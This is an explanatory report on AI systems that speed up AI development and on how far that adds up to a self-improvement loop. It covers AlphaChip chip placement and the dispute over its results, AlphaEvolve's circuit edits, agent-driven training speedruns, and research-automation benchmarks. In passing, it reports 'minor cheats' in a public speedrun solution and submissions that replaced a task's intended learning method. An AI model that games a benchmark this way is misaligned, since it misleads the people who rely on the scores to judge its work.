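5. Another program calculates the cost of the layout. The reward is the negative of this cost, so a cheaper layout earns more.

With the weights that Google's engineers recommended to outside testers, the cost is

cost = wire length + ½ × congestion + ½ × density

Congestion measures how many wires would have to pass through the same areas, and density measures how tightly the components are packed. All three are quickly estimated proxies for the chip's real speed, power use and area. AlphaChip receives no reward until it has placed the last macro, which is one reason it needs so many attempts.

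AlphaChip's main advantage over older placement software is meant to be that it learns from earlier chips. Its graph network describes a component by its connections, so what it learns on one netlist can carry over to another. For their main results, Mirhoseini and colleagues first trained AlphaChip on 20 TPU blocks for 48 hours, then used it to place new ones. On Ariane, a small open-source processor, a version without pre-training took 48 hours to approach the quality that the pre-trained version reached in six. The first account of the work, *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), reports that AlphaChip becomes faster and better as it sees more netlists. Each new TPU supplies more blocks to learn from, which creates a small loop, but this loop improves only AlphaChip's skill at placement.

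Mirhoseini and colleagues report that engineers need months of intense effort to produce a layout that a factory can make, whereas AlphaChip takes less than six hours. They found that its layouts matched or beat those of human experts in power, speed and area. The two times aren't directly comparable, because the months include revisions after tools used later in the process have found problems, while the six hours cover one run of an already trained network. In a later comparison by outside researchers, human experts took less than 12 hours to place the macros of each design.

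### Where Google has used it

*That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) lists AlphaChip layouts for 10 blocks of TPU v5e, 15 of TPU v5p, 25 of the next generation, Trillium, and seven of Axion, Google's data-center CPU. Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence's Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future* counts four TPU generations with AlphaChip layouts, probably because it includes an earlier TPU, since Goldie and colleagues describe their three as additional ones. Outside Google, the chip company MediaTek has extended the method for its own chips, including a Dimensity processor for phones, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip*.

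In May 2020, Google ran a blind comparison on 20 TPU blocks. The engineer responsible for each block ranked unlabeled layouts by AlphaChip, human experts and two leading commercial programs, and seven other experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial program 13 to 4, with three ties, and the other 15 to 1, with four ties. It also produced the best layout more often than the human experts did. Google has not published the measurements and says that its software licenses forbid public comparisons with the commercial programs.

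AlphaChip's growing use in TPUs is good evidence that its layouts are at least competitive. Google has billions of dollars at stake in these chips, and Goldie and colleagues say it took a long time to win the TPU team's trust, even after AlphaChip outperformed human experts on the measurements. But neither this use nor the blind test shows how AlphaChip compares with the best placement software on other chips, or with newer versions of that software. Goldie and colleagues also don't estimate how much faster or cheaper the finished TPUs became.

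### The dispute over AlphaChip's results

Critics mainly object that Mirhoseini and colleagues compared AlphaChip with weak alternatives. One of these was simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s. It starts with a layout, makes random changes such as swapping two macros, and keeps the changes that improve the layout. Early on it also accepts many changes that make the layout worse, so that it doesn't get stuck on one that no single change can improve. In 2022, a group at Google wrote a draft reporting that a better version of simulated annealing beat AlphaChip. Google declined to publish the draft. According to Goldie and colleagues, an internal committee found that the draft's experiments did not support its conclusions, and simple scripts produced much better AlphaChip results than the draft reported.

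Outside researchers Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) then tested the method in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*. They rebuilt the parts that Google had not released as readable code and compared the method with other placement methods. In *The False Dawn*, Markov (2023) combined their results with those of the Google draft, which he had co-written, and concluded that AlphaChip was worse than human designers, simulated annealing and commercial software. A later version appeared in the *Communications of the ACM* in 2024 as *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*.

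Many participants had a stake in the outcome. Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing design software. Kahng and Cheng had helped write RePlAce, the rival automatic method that AlphaChip had outperformed in the *Nature* paper. Goldie and colleagues were defending their own paper.

In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie and colleagues reply that Cheng and colleagues did not test AlphaChip as *Nature* described it, because they left out pre-training. Goldie and colleagues compare this to judging a Go program that has never seen a game of Go. Cheng and colleagues also used 26 programs to collect experience instead of 512, and 8 GPUs instead of 16. They stopped some training runs before the runs had converged, and their test designs used 45- and 12-nanometer manufacturing technology, while Google works at 7 nanometers and below.

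Cheng and colleagues reran most of the experiments to answer these serious objections. Their new study, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, passed peer review at an engineering journal in December 2025.

For pre-training, they started from a network that Google had already trained on 20 TPU blocks. Google released it in August 2024 and announced it a month later in Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*. They increased the number of experience collectors from 26 to 256. They stopped there, at half of Google's 512, because work by Google's researchers indicated that more collectors speed up training without improving the result. They kept 8 GPUs because the same researchers had recommended it, and allowed twice as many rounds of training as Google's instructions suggest. They also added 7-nanometer designs, including Google's version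 of Ariane.

Pre-training helped in some cases. On an enlarged Ariane with 532 macros, AlphaChip failed to learn from scratch but succeeded when it started from Google's trained network. On the ordinary Ariane, the pre-trained versions took about as long to reach a good layout as the version trained from scratch, whereas Google's researchers had found a fivefold difference.

The overall ranking hardly changed. Cheng and colleagues tested three processor designs in each of three manufacturing technologies. Simulated annealing reached the lowest proxy cost in six of the nine cases and AlphaChip in three. A commercial program from Cadence produced the shortest wires in eight. On the two larger designs, human experts beat pre-trained AlphaChip on the final measurements in five of six cases. However, AlphaChip did better than simulated annealing on signal timing in most cases.

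The table shows one of the nine cases, a four-core processor called BlackParrot with 220 macros in 7-nanometer technology. Total lateness is the combined time by which signals miss the deadline set by the clock, so lower is better.

| Method | Wire length | Total lateness | Time to place the macros |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained by Google | 8.88 m | 1,449 ns | 58 hours |
| Simulated annealing | 7.27 m | 425 ns | 10 hours |
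| RePlAce | 6.72 m | 590 ns | 12 minutes |
| Cadence's commercial program | 6.10 m | 240 ns | 39 minutes |
| Human experts | 6.52 m | 357 ns | under 12 hours |

AlphaChip also needed far more computation than the other methods. On the 45-nanometer version of the same processor, Cheng and colleagues count about 21,500 CPU-hours for AlphaChip, 900 for simulated annealing and fewer than 3 for the Cadence program, treating each GPU as ten CPUs.

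Their setup accounts for part of the gap in running time. They estimate that it trained about 2.6 times more slowly than Google's, and they also doubled the length of training. The 532-macro design took 189 hours. Correcting for both factors would reduce that to about 36 hours, which is still longer than the 6 hours Google reported for its blocks and the 10 hours simulated annealing took on a single server.

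### Starting positions, the proxy and commercial tools

The new tests did not support one of the original criticisms. Before AlphaChip begins, Google's process uses rough positions from a commercial synthesis program to help group the standard cells. In 2023, Cheng and colleagues found that this information could shorten the wires by up to 10%, so the commercial program might have accounted for some of AlphaChip's success. Goldie and colleagues replied that AlphaChip never receives those positions. They also repeated the process without them on a block of the sixth-generation TPU, and the wires were slightly shorter. Cheng and colleagues then tried four alternatives with the newer version of AlphaChip, including one with no starting positions, and found almost no difference in the finished designs.

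Their criticism of the proxy is better supported. They took 30 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane with low proxy costs, completed each design, and compared the layouts' ranking by proxy cost with their ranking on each final measurement. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical, and 0 would mean they were unrelated. The correlation was 0.40 for wire length and 0.32 for power, but only 0.05 to 0.09 for the two measures of timing. Among layouts with low proxy costs, a lower cost therefore barely predicts which chip will run faster.

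On Google's version of Ariane, for example, pre-trained AlphaChip's layout had a proxy cost of 0.761 and the human experts' layout 1.126, yet the experts' wires were slightly shorter by a later estimate. Most of the experts' higher cost came from congestion and density. Goldie and colleagues reply that machine learning often uses proxies that are only loosely tied to the real goal, such as training language models to predict the next word. That reply is fair if the results are good anyway, but the two sides dispute whether they are. AlphaEvolve's tile search did not rely on such a proxy, because its evaluator timed the kernel on real chips.

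Goldie and colleagues also object to the comparison with the Cadence program because it came out years after their method and its secret code might build on their work. Cheng and colleagues respond that Cadence has offered the placer since 2019. They ran the 2019, 2020 and 2021 versions on Ariane and found similar results, so later borrowing from AlphaChip probably doesn't explain Cadence's lead.

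Reproducibility is still a problem on both sides. Google has released AlphaChip's code, and a second Google team replicated the *Nature* results before the release. But two parts, including the one that scores layouts, are available only as compiled programs without source code. Most of the original TPU data is secret, and Google did not provide benchmark results when Communications of the ACM asked for them. Cheng and colleagues knew of no published reproduction by outsiders as of November 2025, and they saw identical AlphaChip runs succeed once and fail the next time. Goldie and colleagues say they asked more than ten times for the netlists behind the 2023 comparison and never received them. The newer study's code and test designs are public, and other researchers have reproduced its simulated annealing results.

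*Nature* reviewed the paper again after the criticism. It attached an editor's note in September 2023 and completed the review in April 2024, when an editor wrote that "there is little that actually needs correcting." In September 2024, *Nature* published an addendum with more detail on the method and removed the note. The review supports the paper's integrity, which Markov had attacked. But it came before Cheng and colleagues' new experiments and did not settle whether AlphaChip is better than the best alternatives.

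Google's results and the outside results do not directly contradict each other, because they come from different designs. AlphaChip was trained on TPU blocks, and it may work much better on other TPU blocks than on the general-purpose processors that Cheng and colleagues used. Cheng and colleagues also deliberately tested the method from *Nature*. Google now recommends combining AlphaChip with DREAMPlace, a newer program for placing standard cells, so Google's current process may be better than the one they measured. On public designs, though, there is little reason to prefer AlphaChip to a commercial program that takes less than an hour.

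Other researchers still use learning but have changed the task. *Reinforcement Learning Policy as Macro Regulator Rather than Macro Placer* (2024) criticizes existing learned placers for training slowly, transferring poorly to new chips and offering no guarantee about the finished design. Its system adjusts an existing layout instead of starting with an empty chip, so it receives useful feedback after each move. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) proposes learning the reward from experts' layouts. Experts also consider factors such as power delivery and the empty space around macros, which the three-part proxy leaves out.

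### Ricursive Intelligence

Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, AlphaChip's lead authors, founded the company Ricursive Intelligence in 2025 to automate much more of chip design. Peddie's *AI firm uses AI to speed up chip design* reports that by January 2026 the company had raised $335 million at a valuation of $4 billion, with fewer than ten employees. The founders want to cut design time from years to weeks. They also explicitly describe a loop in which AI designs better chips and those chips train better AI.

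The investors Chahal, Mhatre and Cader (2026) write in *Investing in Ricursive Intelligence* that a shorter design cycle would let companies develop AI models and chips together. If a design took weeks, chip designers could start with a model that already exists instead of trying to predict future ones.

AI could save a lot of time and money in chip design. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence* estimates that the most advanced chips take 18 to 36 months to design and that a 3-nanometer design costs $600–650 million, roughly 50–70% of it for human labor. Sequoia is an investor in Ricursive, but its estimate of design time is consistent with the two to three years that Google's engineers say a new chip takes to reach a data center.

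AlphaChip's record is weak evidence that Ricursive can reach its goal. Even if AlphaChip cut macro placement to hours, the rest of the design would take most of its usual time. To finish in weeks, the company would have to speed up the architecture, RTL, verification and all the physical design, including repeated returns to earlier steps. Peddie also reports that critics say self-improving AI has so far worked only on narrow tasks.

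### AlphaEvolve's changes to TPU circuits

AlphaChip is a specialized network that Google trained for chip placement, so improving Gemini doesn't improve AlphaChip's layouts. AlphaEvolve's work on circuits is closer to a recursive loop, because Gemini proposes the changes and also runs on TPUs.

Google DeepMind asked AlphaEvolve to reduce the area and power use of an important arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix unit without changing what the circuit computes. Engineers had already heavily optimized the circuit's Verilog code, but AlphaEvolve found a simple edit that removed unnecessary bits.

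Google DeepMind does not identify the bits, but bits can be unnecessary when the code reserves more of them than a result needs. For example, the largest product of two 8-bit whole numbers is 255 × 255, or 65,025, which fits in 16 bits. If the code reserves 18 bits for the product, the top two are always zero, and their storage and wiring serve no purpose. The matrix unit repeats its arithmetic circuits thousands of times, so a tiny saving in each can add up.

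A circuit error is much more serious than a slow kernel, because nobody can edit a chip after it is made. Google DeepMind required the new circuit to pass "robust verification methods", which it doesn't name, and TPU designers confirmed that the circuit was correct. Chip designers commonly use equivalence checking, in which software proves that two circuits give the same outputs for every possible input. This method works well for edits to small arithmetic circuits, and it is stronger than the random tests used to check most AI-written kernels.

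Google planned to include the edit in an upcoming TPU and called it Gemini's first direct contribution to TPU arithmetic circuits. According to the white paper, the synthesis tools that later process the code had independently found the same saving. The finished chip would therefore probably have had nearly the same circuit without AlphaEvolve. The public announcement from the same month doesn't mention the synthesis tools' finding.

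AlphaEvolve's edit helps the design process, but it is very weak evidence that AI can make TPUs faster. With the unnecessary bits gone from the source code, engineers can estimate the circuit's size more accurately before they run the later tools, and they don't have to rely on those tools to remove the bits. AlphaEvolve wrote the edit in Verilog, so the designers could read and check it as they would a colleague's. Google DeepMind says the approach could shorten design time but gives no estimate.

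In May 2026, Google DeepMind quoted Jeff Dean, then its chief scientist, as saying that AlphaEvolve had proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next-generation TPUs. The company also said that AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing those chips. *Google chief scientist Jeff Dean leaves after 27 years* (Ramesh, 2026) reports that Dean, who had co-written both the *Nature* paper and *That Chip Has Sailed*, left in August to start Discovery Loop, a company that automates scientific and engineering experiments.

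The 2026 circuit is probably not the one from 2025, since removing unused bits is hardly counterintuitive, but the announcement doesn't include enough detail to confirm this. It also omits the circuit's function, the savings in area or power, and whether synthesis tools would have found the same improvement. If the design really is counterintuitive, the tools may well have missed it, because they mostly apply known rules. That would make the second result more valuable than the first, but nobody outside Google can tell by how much without published measurements.

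Even with a precise figure for the circuit, the saving for the whole chip depends on the circuit's share of the chip's power, as in Amdahl's law. If a circuit and its copies use 10% of a chip's power and a new design cuts that by 5%, the chip uses 0.5% less power. Training costs fall by an even smaller percentage, because they also include buying the chips, the buildings, the network and the cooling.

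### How long a better chip takes to reach training

Unlike a new tiling rule, a new layout or circuit can speed up AI training only after engineers finish and check the chip design, a factory makes the chips, and data centers install enough of them to train a large model.

Improvements to AlphaChip can take years to reach a public TPU. Its layouts for TPU v5e went to the factory in August 2020, those for v5p in September 2021 and those for Trillium in October 2022. In November 2024, more than two years later, Goldie and colleagues still described Trillium as Google's latest public TPU. Anything AlphaChip learned or Google improved after Trillium's layouts went to the factory could help only later chips.

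Google also keeps using older chips alongside new ones. If AI makes a new TPU 1% more efficient and that TPU provides a quarter of the computing for training in its first year, the average gain that year is only 0.25%. The benefit grows as Google replaces its older chips. A better circuit saves power for as long as the chip is in use, whereas engineers may have to tune a kernel again for the next model.

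Shortening the design time brings a chip out earlier but does not change the chip itself. How much this helps depends on how quickly chips are improving. By Jouppi and colleagues' figures, peak TPU speed rose 50-fold between 2017 and 2025, or roughly 4% per month. At that pace, if a whole generation arrived one month earlier, Google's chips would be on average about 4% faster at any given date, which is more than most layout improvements are likely to achieve.

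This calculation overstates the contribution of AI design tools. Much of the increase came from better manufacturing technology and larger chips, and a layout program can't make a new factory process available sooner. Speeding up one design step also gets the chip finished sooner only if the rest of the project was waiting for that step. If AlphaChip finishes a layout two months early while other engineers are still checking the RTL, the tape-out date stays the same. Designers can still use the saved time to try more layouts and choose the best, which leads to a better chip.

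Google has not published any change in tape-out dates or gain in chip performance that it attributes to AlphaChip or AlphaEvolve. Chips take so long to produce that the model that suggests a circuit will be out of date by the time the chip is ready. The AlphaEvolve of early 2025 used Gemini 2.0, and by the time of the 2026 compiler experiments, Google's researchers were already using Gemini 3 Pro.

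## Agents that rewrite whole training programs

A faster kernel or a better chip does the same training arithmetic in less time. An agent that can edit the whole training program can also change the arithmetic by altering the model's architecture, how it receives data, or the optimizer. A good change lets a model reach the same quality with fewer operations, so the chip's peak speed doesn't limit the gain.

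*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that a compounding loop would have to get most of its gains from rewriting whole training programs, which can improve the learning algorithm. Hardware limits how fast kernels can get, and faster kernels often need retuning for the next chip or model, while a better learning algorithm carries over to every later training run.

Searching over training programs requires many complete training runs, so nearly all published tests use small models. The tests usually set a target quality for the model and measure how quickly the new program trains it to that level.

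### The nanoGPT speedrun

The best-known test of this kind is the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest with records going back to May 2024. Contestants train a language model with 124 million parameters on eight H100 GPUs until its validation loss falls to 3.28, and the shortest time wins. Validation loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't trained on. At 3.28, the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 27 equally likely tokens.

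Contestants may change almost everything else. In the talk *the era of (auto) research*, Bakouch (2026) gives the training and validation data as the only real constraint, though contestants may still change how the program feeds in the data. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes one such change, which gives each GPU the beginnings of at least 16 different documents per step.

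METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, classified all 77 records up to March 2026. Together they cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. Changes that METR rates as shallow or moderate, such as tuning a setting or adapting a known method, made training about 21 times as fast. One contestant gained 30% essentially by switching to a newly released attention library. Ideas taken directly from papers or libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted ideas contributed a further factor of 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest contributed a further factor of 1.6.

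*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could reproduce improvements that people had already made. Between late 2025 and early 2026, four new records were each credited to an AI agent and a person. One agent fused several operations into a single kernel, and another improved a kernel's memory access. A third, called Station, found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the program's settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

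METR doesn't rate any of the four as a deep idea, but adds that recent records set by humans look much the same. It is also unclear how much the people directed the agents, or how many attempts failed.

### Recursive's results

The company Recursive, which is unrelated to the similarly named chip-design company Ricursive Intelligence, builds a system that proposes an idea, implements it, runs the experiment and uses the result to choose the next one. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reports three results from June 2026:

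| Benchmark | Measure | Previous best | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT speedrun | Training time, lower is better | 79.7 s | 77.5 s |
| NanoChat Autoresearch | Loss after five minutes of training, lower is better | 0.9372 | 0.9109 |
| SOL-ExecBench | Kernel score, higher is better | 0.699 | 0.754 |

The speedrun gain is 2.8% on a program that dozens of people had already spent two years optimizing. The kernel result closes 18% of the gap to a perfect score on the benchmark that CompoundingKernel led in November.

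The second benchmark, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, gives a program five minutes on one GPU and measures the loss in bits per byte of text. The previous best solution came from a public collaboration between several dozen people and hundreds of their agents. Recursive first removed some minor cheats from that solution and retested it with ten random seeds, the starting numbers that make each training run slightly different. Recursive's solution reaches the quality of Karpathy's original overnight search about 1.3 times as fast as the public project's best.

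Recursive also started its system from a plain Transformer with a standard optimizer. The loss fell from 1.059 to 0.9344, slightly better than the public project's best. The system can therefore assemble a competitive training program from a weak start, but it may not have rediscovered the methods involved, because, as Recursive points out, the underlying language models may already know many of the public techniques.

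### Anthropic's 52-fold speedup

The largest reported speedup comes from a test that Anthropic repeats with each model it releases. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude edits the code, runs it, times it and tries again.

In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, the average for Claude Mythos Preview was about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

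The goal and the checks stay the same from model to model, so the rise in speedup from 3 times to 52 times is good evidence that Claude got much better at this task. Mythos Preview's programs were about 17 times as fast as Opus 4's. The comparison with people is less complete because it covers only a few hours of human work. Speedrun contestants made their own starting program 31 times as fast, but they took almost two years and could build on one another's records.

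The 52-fold figure depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic cautions in a footnote that the figure "should not be read as a real-world training speedup". Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August 2026, describes Anthropic's test as optimizing a model on a CPU node. Such a program doesn't exchange data among thousands of accelerators, which takes up part of a frontier run.

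Utilization limits the speedup that faster code could give such a run. If the run already achieves 40% of its chips' peak speed, doing the same arithmetic at full peak speed would make it only 2.5 times as fast. Any further gain would have to come from doing less arithmetic, and frontier developers have already adopted many of the known ways to do that.

### OpenAI's self-improvement index

The internal research tasks on which GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5.5 by 16 points make up OpenAI's RSI Index, named after recursive self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) gives the two scores as 57.9% and 41.7%, along with results for four separate tests:

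| Test | Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find the causes of real bugs in OpenAI's experiments | 50% | 68.3% |
| KernelGen 1P | Write fast kernels for OpenAI's own hardware | 29.3% | 61.1% |
| NanoGPT | Speed up a small training program on one H100 | 2.65% | 9.69% |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a pretrained model on a chosen benchmark within five hours | 38.8% | 50.3% |

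These four scores average 47.3% for Sol and 30.2% for GPT-5.5, which does not match the index. The model's system card describes a fifth test, based on machine-learning competitions. Including it with equal weight would not explain the difference either, because Luna, the smallest GPT-5.6 model, would have to score above 100% on it. OpenAI has not published the index's weights or a full list of its components, so outsiders can't tell which abilities account for the 16-point rise.

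The separate scores are easier to interpret. The debugging test uses 41 bugs that took experienced researchers hours or days to solve. On NanoGPT, the score is the share of training time saved, so Sol's 9.69% means that its program ran about 1.11 times as fast as the starting one. Terra, the mid-sized model, did better, saving 14.5%. The best human solution saves 72.38%, which makes it 3.6 times as fast as the starting program.

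Sol's 1.11-fold gain and Mythos Preview's 52-fold gain both come from speeding up a small training program. The models differ, but much of the gap probably comes from differences in the starting code and the time allowed. OpenAI states that its test does not show that a model can design and operate frontier-scale pretraining, and it placed all three GPT-5.6 models below its "High" threshold for self-improvement.

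The index is hard to track over time because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for the next flagship model, does not list an index score.

### Whether agents change how a model learns

A faster program may contain no new idea about learning. The nanoGPT contest has a second track that counts training steps instead of seconds, so contestants gain nothing from faster code. They can change the optimizer, the parameters' starting values and some numerical settings.

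In May 2026, the company Prime Intellect let two coding agents work on this track for two weeks. The company's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry. The agents made about 10,000 training runs and used about 14,000 GPU-hours.

Prime Intellect suspected that its agents had relied too much on other contestants' entries, so it cut off internet access for a larger experiment in August. The agents started from a program that needed 3,290 steps, and by then the human record was 2,600. The company extended each model's most promising run.

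| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726, after 8.7 days | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920, after 2.9 days | 53.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018, after 3.0 days | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042, after 6.1 days | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234, after 1.1 days | 8.1% |

Newer models generally did better, even when compared after the same first 24 hours. Small differences between models mean little, because two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps at that point.

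Prime Intellect found that the models mostly came up with the same ideas, but the stronger ones ran better experiments. Weaker models dropped an idea after one bad result, and Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful method because of its own bugs. Stronger models retested borderline results and retried failed ideas after the program had changed. Fable 5 tested pairs of changes that made the program worse individually but improved it together. None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method.

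AI4AI-Bench addresses a similar question for a wider range of training. It uses ten research programs, each with a different kind of algorithm, such as supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or removing unneeded parameters from a trained model. An agent has four hours on one GPU to rewrite each program, with a quick approximate test to guide it. The researchers then run the new code from scratch for up to 12 hours and score the resulting model with a test that the agent could not use.

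The original program scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1. The average across 290 attempts was 0.166. The best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250, about a sixth of the way from the original program's score to a perfect one. In 124 attempts, the result was worse than the original program.

These scores make the agents look weaker than they are, because a perfect score is unattainable on several tasks. On one task, a model would have to predict every token of a set of Wikipedia articles with complete certainty to score 1. The 124 failures are more informative because they aren't measured against an unattainable score.

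Chi and colleagues then had a language model classify what each submission had changed. Of the 263 it could classify, 141 left the learning method alone and changed things like the length of training, the batch size or which saved version of the model to keep. The other 122 changed how the model learned, through its data, its optimizer or the loss (the quantity that training is meant to reduce). Those 122 averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the 141.

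Stronger systems changed the learning method more often, so some of this gap may come from their strength rather than from the change itself. The share of submissions that changed the method also rose with reasoning effort, from 8% at the lowest setting to 64% at the highest, while the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. An agent that keeps the existing method at low effort may therefore be able to change it but not try.

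Some of the best results came from replacing the original method. One task trains a model to solve puzzles by reinforcement learning. The submissions with perfect scores instead generated many puzzles, computed the best move at each step and trained the model to copy those moves. This works very well when a program can compute the right answers, but it would not help with the many problems where nobody can, which are a main reason for using reinforcement learning. Excluding this task, submissions that changed the learning method still did better than those that kept it (0.182 versus 0.128).

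Automated search can also improve on reinforcement learning. An evolutionary search in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) found a method that scored 69.4% on a post-training task, compared with 48.0% for GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for language models.

### Choosing experiments better than experts

When each experiment is a training run, an agent that needs fewer experiments uses less compute. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this ability separately from coding. The model under test describes an experiment in words, a fixed coding agent writes and runs it, and the model reads the report and plans the next one. The eight tasks include choosing pretraining data, pretraining a language model and fine-tuning one. Each attempt gets 40 hours on a single H100.

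At least two of the 24 human experts attempted each task under the same conditions. The researchers used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline and calculated how much computing a model needed to match it. If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score and the model took 20, the model's multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 reached a multiplier of 2.3. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because results vary a lot between tasks. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, most of which was salary. The baseline is the best of a few people on each task, so the multiplier is weak evidence of how Opus 5.5 compares with the world's best researcher on that problem.

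The multiplier for the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. But it measures only how soon a model matches the expert or the expert matches the model. Jaffe and Sherburn also compared final scores after the full 40 hours, and that measure doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Recent models have therefore become much quicker at reaching good results, while their final results have improved more slowly.

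The researchers used a language model to judge the originality of 540 submissions by AI systems. Most adjusted a known recipe or combined known methods, and none contained a component new to the literature. The experts' submissions didn't either, so the lack of new components doesn't distinguish AI systems from people. Forty hours on one GPU may be too little for a new method to beat a good combination of old ones.

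The experts were better at judging whether a result was real. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. Many agents in Prime Intellect's runs did measure this variation, but their instructions had mentioned it and required eight training runs to confirm a record.

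Frontier research also seldom comes with a quick, reliable score. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the validation data from the models. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts could see the score, so the lower figures probably understate how well the models would compare with people under the same conditions.

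### Which small-scale improvements work in large training runs

The clearest case of transfer from the speedrun is Muon, an optimizer that appeared in its third record. Most optimizers adjust each parameter separately, but Muon adjusts a whole matrix of parameters together and evens out the changes so that a few strong directions don't dominate. Two Chinese companies later used it to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, which are very large language models.

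People invented Muon, and it is an exception even among the human records. METR reserves the label "breakthrough" for new research that others adopt widely, and has not given it to any of the four records credited to AI agents.

Ideas have also moved into the speedrun from elsewhere. The first 20 records mostly updated the small program with methods researchers already knew. Meta's Llama 3, for example, uses the same technique as one speedrun entry to stop tokens in one document from attending to those in another. Much of the 31-fold speedup is therefore unavailable to a frontier developer that already uses these methods.

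Other changes may help only small models. One speedrun record added a table of information about pairs of neighboring tokens. A model with 124 million parameters may benefit from being given these patterns directly, but a much larger model could gain little because it has enough capacity to learn them. METR cites research by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the largest efficiency gains came from innovations whose benefits grow with scale, such as the Transformer. An agent that tests ideas only on small models could therefore keep tricks that stop working at larger scales and discard ideas that would help only in a large run.

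One project run largely by AI agents did test its result at a larger scale. Anthropic gave Claude agents the open safety problem of using a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and recovered 23% of the performance lost through weak supervision. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. However, Anthropic reports that the result "didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models". The project studied supervision rather than training speed, but it had the same weakness as the speedruns, since the agents could improve only what their small experiments measured.

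AI systems can also help with production training without inventing anything. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that a researcher gave Sol a brief prompt, and Sol found the settings, chose the GPUs and started the training. An OpenAI employee later said that Sol had adapted a recipe for the smaller model that mostly existed already from Sol's own post-training. By the employee's estimate, this saved two researchers perhaps two weeks. The estimate covers only research time and doesn't show that the training itself was cheaper.

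Checking a new training method at full size is much harder than timing a kernel on a chip. To confirm a record on the optimizer track, Prime Intellect trains the model eight times and requires an average loss slightly below the target, which leaves only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing by luck. Nobody can train a frontier model eight times to test one change, so developers have to try it on progressively larger models and judge whether the benefit lasts. A better agent can only partly reduce the time and computing this takes.

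Transfer also determines whether a search saves more compute than it uses. Prime Intellect's agents used 14,000 GPU-hours in May to cut the number of training steps by 2%. Each of their runs took about 1.4 GPU-hours, so it would take about half a million of them to save that much compute. If the whole 2% carried over to a large model, a single run of 700,000 GPU-hours would be enough, and training a 100-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens takes more than that.

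## When one efficiency gain helps produce the next

If a search saves more computing than it uses, the developer can use part of the difference to look for the next saving. A search can also save engineers' time, which they can use for more research. A better model saves their time too, because it can do more of their work. The strength of a loop depends on how much of the saved computing and time goes into finding further gains.

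### Saved computing and saved time

AI developers use the computing they save to run experiments, which take far more computing than the final training runs of released models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final runs took about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. The rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model.

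With that split, a kernel that shortens only the final run by 1% frees 0.1% of research computing. If the experiments use the same kernel and gain as much from it, it frees 1%. Google collected the matrix shapes for Gemini's kernel from the kernel's users, who probably include researchers running experiments. However, Google DeepMind reports the saving only for Gemini's training.

With 1% more computing, developers can run about 1% more experiments. They probably make less than 1% more discoveries, because they tend to run the most promising experiments first. Kernel searches benefit more directly from extra computing, because the number of reliable timings on real chips limits them.

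When AI saves engineers time, they can use that time to make further improvements. AlphaEvolve cut the time needed to tune a kernel from weeks or months to days, but tuning kernels is only one of many jobs in AI development. Suppose kernel tuning takes up 2% of a company's engineering time and AlphaEvolve does 90% of that work. That frees 1.8% of engineering time, and even a perfect kernel tuner could free only 2%. To save much more, AI has to take over other kinds of work.

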